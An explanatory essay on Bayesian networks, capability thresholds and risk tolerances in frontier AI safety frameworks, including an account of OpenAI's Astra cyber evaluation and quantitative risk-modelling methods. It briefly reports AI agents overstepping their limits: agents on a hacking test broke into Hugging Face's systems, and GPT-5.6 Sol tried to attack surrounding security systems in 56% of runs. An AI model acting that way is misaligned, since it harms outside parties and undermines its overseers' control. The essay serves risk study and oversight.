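# Bayesian networks for checking whether an AI developer keeps within its risk thresholds

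## Risk tolerances, capability thresholds and Bayesian networks

Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which describe the catastrophic harms they want to prevent, the abilities that would make a model dangerous, and the safeguards they will add once a model has those abilities. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies with such a framework. The company, an auditor or a regulator then has to check whether the company is keeping within its own limits, and the check has to be repeated because models gain new tools and attackers learn new methods. xAI (2026), the developer of the Grok models, commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year and allows for smaller ones in between, for instance after a serious incident.

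A Bayesian network is one possible tool for checking whether an AI developer keeps within its risk thresholds. It is a probability model drawn as a diagram, with arrows joining the variables. Users enter test results, incident data and expert estimates, and the network calculates the probability of an outcome, such as harm above the developer's limit. Engineers and doctors have used such networks for decades, but applying them to AI is much newer. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose them for cyberattacks and describe their use in AI risk management as underexplored.

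### Limits and indicators

A *risk tolerance* is the level of harm, stated as likelihood and severity, that a developer commits not to exceed. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend writing it as a maximum chance per year of damage of a given size. Where the damage can't be quantified, they would accept a described scenario with a probability attached, such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a tolerance of this kind for aircraft, allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or roughly one in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

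None of the AI developers that Stelling and colleagues sampled had published a risk tolerance that combined probability with severity. The closest equivalent is a threshold for severity alone. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026, covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but it does not state what probability it would accept.

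Many writers call the same limit a "risk threshold". In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) define a risk threshold by the probability and severity of harm, and note that scholars disagree about whether it differs from a risk tolerance.

A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The threshold concerns what the model could do for such people, not how many of them would try or how often they would get past the safeguards. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) likewise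 describe a capability as a source of risk rather than a risk itself in their workshop paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

Thresholds of this sort often depend on *uplift*, the increase in an attacker's success, volume or damage from using an AI model, compared with a stated baseline. In its tiers for biological and chemical threats, OpenAI compares a novice using the model with a novice using the tools of 2021. For the harder task of inventing new weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. The same model could show large uplift against one baseline and less against the other.

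Developers cannot measure a risk tolerance or a capability directly, so they need measurable proxies. A *key risk indicator* is a proxy for the level of risk, such as a benchmark score or an incident rate. A *key control indicator* shows how well a safeguard works and has a target that the safeguard must meet. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records an example of each that xAI published in August 2025. For loss of control, xAI used the rate of dishonest answers on the MASK honesty benchmark, which was to stay below 1 in 2. For biological and chemical misuse, its models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries.

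By the definitions above, the 1-in-20 figure is a control indicator because it measures how often refusals fail. The Future of Life Institute instead lists it under risk tolerance, although it doesn't specify an amount of harm. Stelling and colleagues, by contrast, found no measurable target for deployment safeguards in any framework, including xAI's. A more recent candidate is the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, it should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour.

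Campos and colleagues link these quantities with a rule that if a risk indicator reaches a certain value, a control indicator must reach a matching value to keep the risk within the tolerance. Any two of the three values determine the third. In their invented example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, needs level 3 security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They concede that such a link is difficult to establish with current methods, because translating a 60% score into dollars of damage per year requires a model of how attacks happen.

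### Keeping a tolerance, reaching a threshold

"Meeting a threshold" can mean two nearly opposite things. Anthropic says it will consider its threshold for automated research "to be met" if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, at which point stronger precautions are due. When Campos and colleagues write that a control threshold must be met, they mean that the safeguard must be good enough. Using different verbs helps avoid confusion. A developer stays within or exceeds its risk tolerance, a model reaches or does not reach a capability threshold, and a safeguard meets or misses its target.

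A developer can stay within its risk tolerance even when a model reaches a capability threshold, provided the safeguards hold. Harm can also exceed the tolerance when no model has reached a threshold, if there are more attackers than the developer assumed or they get more out of a weaker capability. Checking the thresholds therefore shows whether the developer is within its tolerance only if the thresholds are in the right place.

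A developer may be unsure whether a model has reached a threshold. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical, but it paused the work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules and continued testing.

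That was a cautious response, and it fits the company's stated practice of sometimes treating a threshold as crossed when it cannot show otherwise. But "cannot rule out" could describe a 2% chance or a 60% one, and OpenAI leaves the final call to a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

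### How a Bayesian network works

The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised Bayesian networks in the 1980s as a way to reason about many uncertain quantities at once. Each quantity is a *variable* with a set of possible states, and the probabilities of those states add up to 1. In a network about cyberattacks, one variable might be whether a model can write working attack code, another whether an attack succeeds, and a third whether it causes major damage. Variables can have more than two states, or take any value on a scale, such as a sum of money.

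An *arrow* from one variable to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the state of the first, which is called its parent. Each variable has a *probability table* that gives the chance of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. A variable without parents needs only a starting probability for each state. The arrows may not form a loop, so a network without extensions cannot represent how attackers and defenders react to each other.

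The missing arrows matter as much as the ones on the page. Suppose the diagram runs from ability to attack success and from attack success to damage, with no direct arrow from ability to damage. Whoever draws it this way assumes that, once we know whether the attack succeeded, the model's ability tells us nothing further about the damage. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*: damage is independent of ability, given the outcome of the attack. The probability of any combination of states is then a product of entries from the tables:

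P(ability, success, damage) = P(ability) × P(success | ability) × P(damage | success)

The vertical bar means "given". The assumption may be wrong, because a more capable model might also help attackers pick richer targets. The diagram would then need an arrow directly from ability to damage.

Conditional independence keeps the arithmetic manageable. Ten yes-or-no variables with no structure require 1,023 separate probabilities, but only 19 if they form a simple chain. The saving shrinks as arrows are added, because the table for a variable with ten yes-or-no parents has 1,024 rows, and someone has to fill in each one from data or judgment.

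Once the tables are complete, the user can enter *evidence* by fixing a variable at its observed state. An algorithm then recalculates the probabilities of all the other variables. This works both along the arrows, from an ability to the damage it might lead to, and against them, from a test result to the ability that may have produced it. A probability is called a *prior* before the evidence is entered and a *posterior* afterwards.

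### An example with two variables

The smallest useful network has two variables and one arrow. The first variable is whether a model has some dangerous ability, and the second is the result of a test. The arrow runs from the ability to the test result. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the prior probability that the model has the ability is 10%, and the test result depends on the ability as follows.

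| | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| Ability present | 85% | 15% |
| Ability absent | 15% | 85% |

Suppose the test comes back positive. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the ability:

P(ability | positive) = P(positive | ability) × P(ability) / P(positive)

The denominator is the overall probability of a positive result, whether or not the model has the ability. The case where it does contributes 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.085, and the case where it doesn't contributes 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.135, for a total of 0.22. The posterior probability that the model has the ability is therefore 0.085 / 0.22, or about 39%.

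This is lower than many people expect from a test that is right 85% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the ability, and 85 of those would test positive. Of the 900 without it, 135 would also test positive. So only 85 of the 220 models that test positive would have the ability. A negative result lowers the probability to 0.015 / 0.78, or about 2%.

A second positive result, from a different test with the same error rates, would raise the probability from 39% to about 78%. This holds only if the two tests are conditionally independent given the ability, so that they do not tend to err on the same models. If both tests draw on the same pool of questions, the second result raises the probability less.

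The answer also depends heavily on the prior. One positive test raises a prior of 1% to about 5%, and a prior of 30% to about 71%. Changing an input to see how far the result moves is a simple form of *sensitivity analysis*. When analysts are unsure of several inputs at once, they can use *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which they draw many random values for those inputs, recompute the result each time, and report the whole spread of results. A new kind of model may have no track record on which to base the prior. The prior then has to come from *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists, usually in two rounds with a discussion in between.

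Even if the estimate is well founded, 39% is only the probability that the model has an ability. To judge whether the risk is within a tolerance, such as a 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage, one also needs to know who would use the ability, how often the safeguards would stop them, and how much damage a successful attack would do.

There are three main views on how to check whether a developer is within its risk tolerance. Some would rely on capability tests alone, and count the developer as within its limits as long as every model that reaches a threshold has the safeguards the framework requires. Others would use a Bayesian network to link the test results to the risk, with attackers, safeguards and damage as further variables, and calculate the probability that the developer is exceeding its tolerance. A third group would show the evidence to a panel of experts and ask them directly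 how large the total risk is.

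## The case for checking capability thresholds with tests alone

Most developers now rely mainly on capability tests, so they don't have to estimate how much harm a model will cause in a year. The evaluation group METR found capability thresholds in nine of twelve company policies, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

### One cycle, from threat to safeguard

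OpenAI went through a full cycle with its Astra model in August and September 2026, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) covers most of the steps. The cycle begins with a *threat model*, an account of who could cause harm and how. OpenAI considered two threats, that malicious users might attack well-protected systems with Astra's help and that Astra might break into systems without being asked.

To find out whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI first ran ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials led by experts, it broke out of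 a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

OpenAI had said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. The company weighed the benchmarks and the expert trials together rather than relying on any single score.

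Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran classifiers to catch misuse, initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and installed monitors that can stop an agent when it does something unauthorised. It judged that these safeguards would "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model on 3 September, as its *Safety overview* (2026) confirms.

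The judgment about safeguards is the least transparent step. A refusal rate of 91.5% means about one request in twelve got past the model's own training. OpenAI measured the model's ability and part of its protection, but its announcement has no figure for how many of those requests the other layers would stop, how many people would try, or how much risk remained.

### Current wordings

The wording of a threshold determines what the tests have to show. For cyberattacks, the four best-known frameworks differ a good deal.

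| Developer | Framework | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | None |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | High: "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", or automating the discovery and use of relevant flaws. Critical: "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened systems, or new attack strategies carried out from start to finish |
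| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0, September 2025 | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Meta | 2025 | "end-to-end compromise of a best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment", among other outcomes |

A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and an *exploit* is a working attack on a flaw. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI considers what the model can do while Google DeepMind considers how much extra harm would follow. Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent and lists the abilities that would make each one possible.

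Anthropic changed its framework the most in 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers do not. Version 3.0 also removed cyberattacks from the framework. The company had never set an exact threshold for them.

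Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in highly specific detail, ahead of time, which tests will be used to determine whether a model has reached a threshold. It still tests for dangerous abilities but no longer relies on tests alone. It also asks developers for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely, and it publishes a report on its overall risk every three to six months.

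OpenAI classified Astra under its 2025 cyber thresholds, although it had already begun to rewrite the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the existing document dates from 2023, when the Critical level was still hypothetical.

### Why rely on tests

Developers can test a model's abilities before release, when they can still change their plans. One of the best public examples of such a test is TLO, a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In results that Anterola and colleagues collected, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average, though with a smaller computing budget than later models had. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in February 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, averaged 22. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos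 Preview in six. A developer can repeat such a test on every new model and compare the results, but it cannot run a test to find out how many criminals will sign up.

Estimates of harm are much less reliable. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. If a company's tolerance were an extra $1 billion in damage a year, no one could detect that increase in totals this rough. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to calculate expected harm.

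Harm estimates are still useful. Anterola and colleagues follow a 2024 proposal by Koessler and colleagues to use risk estimates to help decide where to set capability thresholds. A company can then argue about the uncertain numbers while it drafts its framework, but once a model reaches a threshold, the company has to respond even if the argument is still going on.

A fixed trigger also makes it easier to act quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had concluded only the night before that Astra might be at the Critical level. Besides pausing some of the work on Astra, the company had already extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Both steps were burdensome. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much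 computing power as the work being monitored.

Anterola and colleagues make the same point by comparing the two models from April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview did better on TLO, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so its policy did not require a response. Anthropic still restricted the model to selected organisations.

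Testing for ability can still miss what a model tends to do with its abilities. Earlier in the summer, agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking test called ExploitGym had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No OpenAI model had reached the Critical level at that time. OpenAI later built a test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra is the more capable attacker, so ranking the two models by ability would have put them in the wrong order for this danger.

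### Five faults in the cyber thresholds

The Berkeley researchers who propose a Bayesian network for cyberattack risk expect capability tests to remain one of the most important parts of setting thresholds. But Jackson and colleagues, at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, found five recurring faults in the thresholds companies had published by January 2026.

They think companies pay too much attention to novel and spectacular attacks. Breaking into a fully patched company network from start to finish, as in Meta's threshold, requires several advances at once. A developer watching for that could miss AI getting steadily better at ordinary crime. The model by Anterola and colleagues gives this some support, because 73% of the extra harm they calculate comes from phishing, fraudulent business emails and common malware. But they concede that this share depends on how they chose to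 divide up the existing damage, so it illustrates the worry but isn't independent evidence for it.

Another complaint is that the thresholds are yes-or-no cut-offs. A model just below the line counts as safe and one just above it as dangerous, even though a handful of tests can't reliably tell them apart. For example, a model that completes an attack in 20% of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. Tests also tend to understate what determined attackers could achieve by combining a model with their existing tools. Results also depend on how much testers spend. On TLO, some models improved by up to 59% when testers let them generate 100 million tokens (fragments of text) instead of 10 million, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off.

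Jackson and colleagues also object to words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant", which companies rarely define. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, for example, covered models that could "significantly help" certain threat actors. In April 2026, as Anterola and colleagues recount, the company admitted that, taking the wording at face value, many existing models already did so, although it did not think they posed the danger it had in mind. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold in May to cover models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that stands in the way of developing such weapons, and in a footnote it put the number of such experts in the hundreds. The new wording is more concrete, but somebody still has to judge when a model is as good as a world-leading specialist.

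Another fault is that many frameworks measure a new model against earlier AI models, not against what people could do without AI. Each release may then look like a small step even when the steps add up to a large increase in risk. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold avoids this by comparing the model with a world without generative AI, whereas OpenAI's cyber thresholds have no stated baseline. The last fault is that frameworks are often unclear about whether they cover the model alone or the model together with its user. The difference matters because an expert may be able to automate an attack with a model that would be of little use to a novice.

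Better drafting could fix the vague words, the missing baselines and the unclear scope. The yes-or-no form is harder to give up, because it also makes a threshold easy to act on.

A few companies have put numbers in their thresholds. Jackson and colleagues mention Magic, a developer of coding models, whose threshold includes a tenfold cut in a malicious expert's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta refers to flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more, on average, to find. xAI defines a catastrophic event as one with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An early version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, would have counted a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out key cyber tasks, but OpenAI later removed the figure and has not publicly explained why.

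These numbers are easier to check than "meaningful uplift". Magic's and Meta's measure what a model can do, while xAI's measures how bad the result would be. None includes a probability, so even a company that applied them perfectly would not know how likely the harm was.

### Common numerical floors

Anterola and colleagues have proposed the most detailed repair that does not need a network. They want a minimum threshold, or *floor*, that applies to every company, together with a shared way of testing for it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds of their own. To find the floor for a type of misuse, they translate each company's wording into a common unit, the expected harm per year. For each kind of attack, this is

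expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. They calculate this with and without AI, and add up the differences over all kinds of attack.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time, and cause $50,000 of damage per success. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises by $8 million to $18 million. The next step is to multiply the added harm by a factor for how widely the model is available. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and lower if only vetted customers have access. It can be higher than 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its protections.

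A floor also needs an indicator that auditors can measure. Anterola and colleagues look for tests that the best models have not yet mastered, that outsiders can replicate, and that bear directly on the risk. They reject the hacking benchmark Cybench because the best models already score about 93%, and choose TLO, although it has not yet been independently replicated. A model reaches their lowest cyber floor when it completes all 32 steps of the TLO attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. The testers must fix the number of attempts in advance, use the same software setup each time, and allow 100 million tokens per attempt. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. Anterola and colleagues think a boundary between never and sometimes succeeding is harder to dispute than one set at, say, a 5% success rate.

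The rule uses the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to avoid reacting to a single lucky run. For two successes in ten attempts, the interval runs from about 3% to 56%. But the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success (about 0.25% for one success in ten), so a single lucky run is still enough to satisfy the rule. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would satisfy the rule in about 10% of tests with ten attempts, but in 63% of tests with a hundred. Requiring the lower end to exceed a small positive value would solve this, but that value would have to be justified.

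The floor would have treated both models from April 2026 alike, since GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview each completed the attack. The best models have already passed this floor, so Anterola and colleagues propose higher ones for finding unknown flaws autonomously and for breaking into hardened targets. They would track these separately because the abilities advance at different speeds.

What a company should do once its model has reached the floor depends on the harm calculation. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a publicly available model with Mythos Preview's level of ability would add $67.9 billion of expected harm a year. They compare this with a reference value of $1 billion, taken from California's law on catastrophic AI risks, though the law applies that amount to a single incident and not to a yearly total. To get below the reference value, a company would have to reduce dangerous access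 to about 1.5% of its level under public release (1 divided by 67.9). If worldwide cybercrime damage were $100 billion instead of $500 billion, the extra harm would fall to $13.6 billion and the target would rise to about 7%.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that little supports these figures. They chose the attack volumes and availability factors themselves, and they ignored the benefits of AI for defenders. Defensive AI could make a large difference to phishing and common malware, which account for most of the total, but even without harm from those sources, $18.25 billion would remain. The only conclusion they consider robust is that public access to such a model exceeds the reference value. Whether restricted access would be enough depends on things that outsiders can't yet check, such as how often criminals get through identity checks or bypass the monitoring.

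The method worked less well for other dangers. It produced no floor for biological weapons, partly because there are no agreed tests for AI help with the later, more physical stages, such as stabilising and spreading an agent. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues dropped expected harm and instead proposed checking whether a model breaks the existing trend in the rate of AI progress.

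Anterola and colleagues would keep their lowest cyber floor even if their harm estimates changed, because models did go from never completing the attack to sometimes completing it. This makes the floor a good alarm, but it can't show that a company is within a tolerance stated in dollars or deaths. For that, the company would need the uncertain harm estimates, which Anterola and colleagues say have a further problem. They add up the kinds of attack as if these were separate, although a stolen password can be the first step in a ransomware attack. They write that a mature version should represent such dependencies with an attack tree or a causal graph.

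## The case for a Bayesian network between the tests and the risk

Anterola and colleagues left the causal graph for a later version of their method, but two groups have already proposed one. SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, models one kind of attack at a time and has applied its method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley propose a wider network, in which model abilities, attackers' methods and defences together determine the probability that the risk has become intolerable.

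Both groups want to close the gap that OpenAI faced with Astra, between the model's test scores and the company's judgment of the remaining risk. A network records such a judgment so that other people can see the numbers behind it and dispute them one at a time. Campos and colleagues, who also work with SaferAI, add that a developer without a stated tolerance still has an implicit one, because its choice of safeguards reflects how much risk it will accept. Most outsiders can't tell what that tolerance is. Jackson and colleagues hope that developers will one day use networks before each release to make "precise and independently verifiable statements" about a model's risk.

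### Building the network

Building the network starts with the risk tolerance, because the tolerance determines the last variable. If the tolerance is a 1% yearly chance of an attack that causes more than $1 billion in damage, the last variable is whether such an attack happens within the year. A limit on average losses would need a different variable. Average losses of about $20 million a year could come from a 2% chance of an attack that causes just over $1 billion in damage, which would exceed this tolerance, or from a steady stream of small thefts, which would not.

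Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe SaferAI's procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. It aims to produce claims of the form "an X% chance of more than $Y in damage". Their estimates cover uncertainty about the average but not the full spread from one attack to the next. They acknowledge that this probably understates the risk when a few extreme attacks cause most of the harm, and they would model those attacks separately.

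The next step is to choose which attacks to model. SaferAI describes an attack by its actor, target and method, which for cyberattacks gives 560 possible combinations. Murray and colleagues drop the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favour attacks with a historical record, plus a few that AI might make possible. Since the tolerance covers all attacks, someone also has to estimate how much of the total risk the chosen attacks represent.

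*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends that modellers work both forward and backward to find the variables for an attack. Working forward, they ask what an ability could lead to. For example, advanced reasoning could lead to the exploitation of a software flaw, which could then cause critical infrastructure to fail. Working backward, they start from a harm and ask what would have to be true for it to happen.

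SaferAI then splits the risk into four factors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups each make four attempts a year, that 1% of attempts succeed, and that one success in 200 causes more than $1 billion in damage. The expected number of such attacks is

100 × 4 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.02 per year

so the chance of at least one is about 2%. An AI model could raise any of these factors. It could attract new attackers, let existing ones work faster, help them past a defence, or increase the ransom they can demand.

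Murray and colleagues usually break the success rate down further, into the steps of the attack, but this can make the estimates less reliable. An expert judging whether a state-backed group will get into a network can draw on how such groups have fared before, whatever route they took. If the modeller divides the question into ten small steps, each expert may imagine a different route, and the combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting once an expert can estimate a step, and leave out steps an attacker could do without.

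The arrows need as much care as the steps. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013) describes a network of about 30 variables for diagnosing root damage in apple trees, which Henrion built in the 1980s with a plant pathologist. The pathologist first drew arrows from records of cold weather to cold stress in the orchard and to reports of cold stress in the region. This implied that once he knew the weather, he could learn nothing more about the orchard from the reports. On reflection he disagreed. Actual cold stress across the region linked the two, and adding it as a separate variable fixed the diagram. General programming skill could play the same role for AI, since it might affect both how well a model writes malware and how well it hides the malware.

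Murray and colleagues first estimate the numbers for a world without AI, using incident records and case studies, and then estimate the effect of AI. As a check, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This suggests that the review can catch gross errors, but a test with one reviewer and three planted errors is too small to show that the other nine numbers were right.

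The network also has to connect to something a developer can measure. SaferAI ranks the tasks in a benchmark by difficulty and asks experts conditional questions, such as how likely a crime group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if it had a model that could solve tasks up to a given one but no harder. The experts answer for about five tasks of rising difficulty, and the modellers fill in the values between them. A new model's score then translates into a probability without another round of interviews. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks because they are cheap to repeat. In principle, incident reports and *red-teaming*, in which experts try to make a system misbehave, could inform the same variables.

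Data can also correct the experts' estimates. Jackson and colleagues propose treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert puts the chance that a phishing email gets past a filter at 20%, and the modeller counts this estimate as ten emails, two of which got through. If 15 of 30 real test emails then get through, the new estimate is (2 + 15) / (10 + 30), or 42.5%. Giving the expert more weight would keep the estimate closer to 20%.

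Once the tables are complete, the user enters the latest evidence and compares the probability of the last variable with the tolerance. SaferAI estimates this probability by Monte Carlo simulation.

The developer has to repeat the comparison at every review. Campos and colleagues would rerun the tests at fixed intervals and whenever training compute has grown by a set proportion. They would also watch for changes outside the company, such as growing criminal use of language models. Jackson and colleagues warn that someone has to update the network's numbers and also check whether its arrows are still right.

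### AND gates, OR gates and leaks

*Gates* are formulas that produce a whole probability table from a few numbers, so that nobody has to fill in every row.

An OR gate applies when any one of several routes is enough and the attacker can try them all. If p₁ to pₖ are the chances of success by each route, then

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

Multiplying the chances that each route fails gives the chance that every route fails. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting into a network by phishing and a 20% chance through a software flaw, the chance of getting in by at least one route is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.

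An AND gate applies when the attacker needs every step. If each p is now the chance of a step given that the earlier ones succeeded, then

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If the same attacker, once inside, manages to run malicious code half of the time, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.44 × 0.5, or 22%.

Sometimes taking one route rules out the others. Murray and colleagues use a CHOICE gate for such cases. Their example is an attacker who can smuggle data out through hidden network traffic or on an insider's USB stick, but won't risk exposure by doing both. If our attacker could try phishing or the software flaw but not both, and picked each half of the time, the chance of getting in would be 25% instead of 44%.

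A *leak* term covers the causes that nobody has drawn. *Abstraction in Belief Networks* (2013) defines it as the probability that the effect occurs when all the causes in the model are absent. With a leak of p₀, the OR gate becomes

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₖ)

A 5% leak raises the chance of getting in from 44% to 46.8%. AND gates can have a similar allowance. *Intelligent tutoring systems by Bayesian nets with noisy gates* (2024) describes a version in which the outcome still has some chance of occurring when a requirement is missing. For example, an attacker who can't write malware may be able to buy it.

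Henrion's apple trees give an idea of how much accuracy a gate sacrifices. Growth late in the season, which makes a tree vulnerable to cold, had three possible causes in his network, so the pathologist had to supply eight probabilities. He put the chance of late growth at 80% after late pruning alone, 60% after a warm autumn alone, and 10% with no known cause. Because the 80% and 60% already include the 10% background, Henrion's formula removes it from each before combining them:

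1 − 0.9 × (0.2 / 0.9) × (0.4 / 0.9) = 91%

The pathologist's own estimate for pruning and a warm autumn together was 90%, so the gate would have given almost the same result with four numbers as he gave with eight. The gate was less accurate for a symptom with more complicated causes, where five numbers replaced 18 and the largest error was 15 percentage points.

Murray and colleagues set all leaks to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they have not included every path to success. This lowers their results, because an extra path can only make it easier for an attacker to succeed.

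A gate also gives the wrong answer if two routes share a step. Suppose both routes begin with a stolen password, which the attacker obtains half the time, and each then has a 40% chance of working. Each route has a 20% chance overall, and an OR gate would combine these chances as 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. But both routes fail without the password, so the correct figure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), or 32%. Murray and colleagues avoid the error by calculating the shared step separately.

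### From a test result to a yearly risk

In the earlier example, a test raised the probability that a model has a dangerous ability from 10% to about 39%. To calculate the risk, the network needs two more variables: whether the safeguards hold, and whether an attack causing more than $1 billion in damage happens within the year. The ability and the safeguards each have an arrow to the attack. The test result has no arrow to the attack because it is only evidence about the ability. The chances of an attack, again with invented numbers, are:

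| | Safeguards hold | Safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ability present | 2% | 20% |
| Ability absent | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The safeguards fail with probability 10%, whether or not the model has the ability. For a model with the ability, the average risk is

0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 20% = 3.8%

Before the test, the model has the ability with probability 10%, so the overall risk is

0.10 × 3.8% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 0.83%

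This is within the tolerance of 1%. A positive result raises the probability of the ability to 38.64%, and the risk becomes

0.3864 × 3.8% + 0.6136 × 0.5% = 1.78%

The risk now exceeds the developer's tolerance, even though the model probably doesn't have the ability. A negative result would have lowered the risk to 0.56%.

Suppose red-teamers then get past the safeguards more often than expected, and the developer raises the failure probability to 30%. The calculation becomes

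0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 20% = 7.4%

0.3864 × 7.4% + 0.6136 × 0.5% = 3.17%

The obvious response is to make the safeguards more reliable. But even if they never failed, the risk would be

0.3864 × 2% + 0.6136 × 0.5% = 1.08%

The developer therefore needs a type of safeguard that leaves less risk when it works as intended. Limiting the model to a small group of vetted customers might do this by reducing the number of people who could attempt an attack. If the new safeguards failed 5% of the time, the 2% in the table would have to fall to about 0.8%.

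The 0.5% in the table is the chance of such an attack when the model lacks the ability, so it acts as a background risk, much like a leak. If the tolerance covers only the risk that the ability adds, the developer can subtract this 0.5%. The risk after a positive test is then 1.28%, which is still too high, but with perfect safeguards it is 0.58%, which is acceptable. So the tolerance has to be defined as a limit on either the total risk or only the added risk before anyone can make the check.

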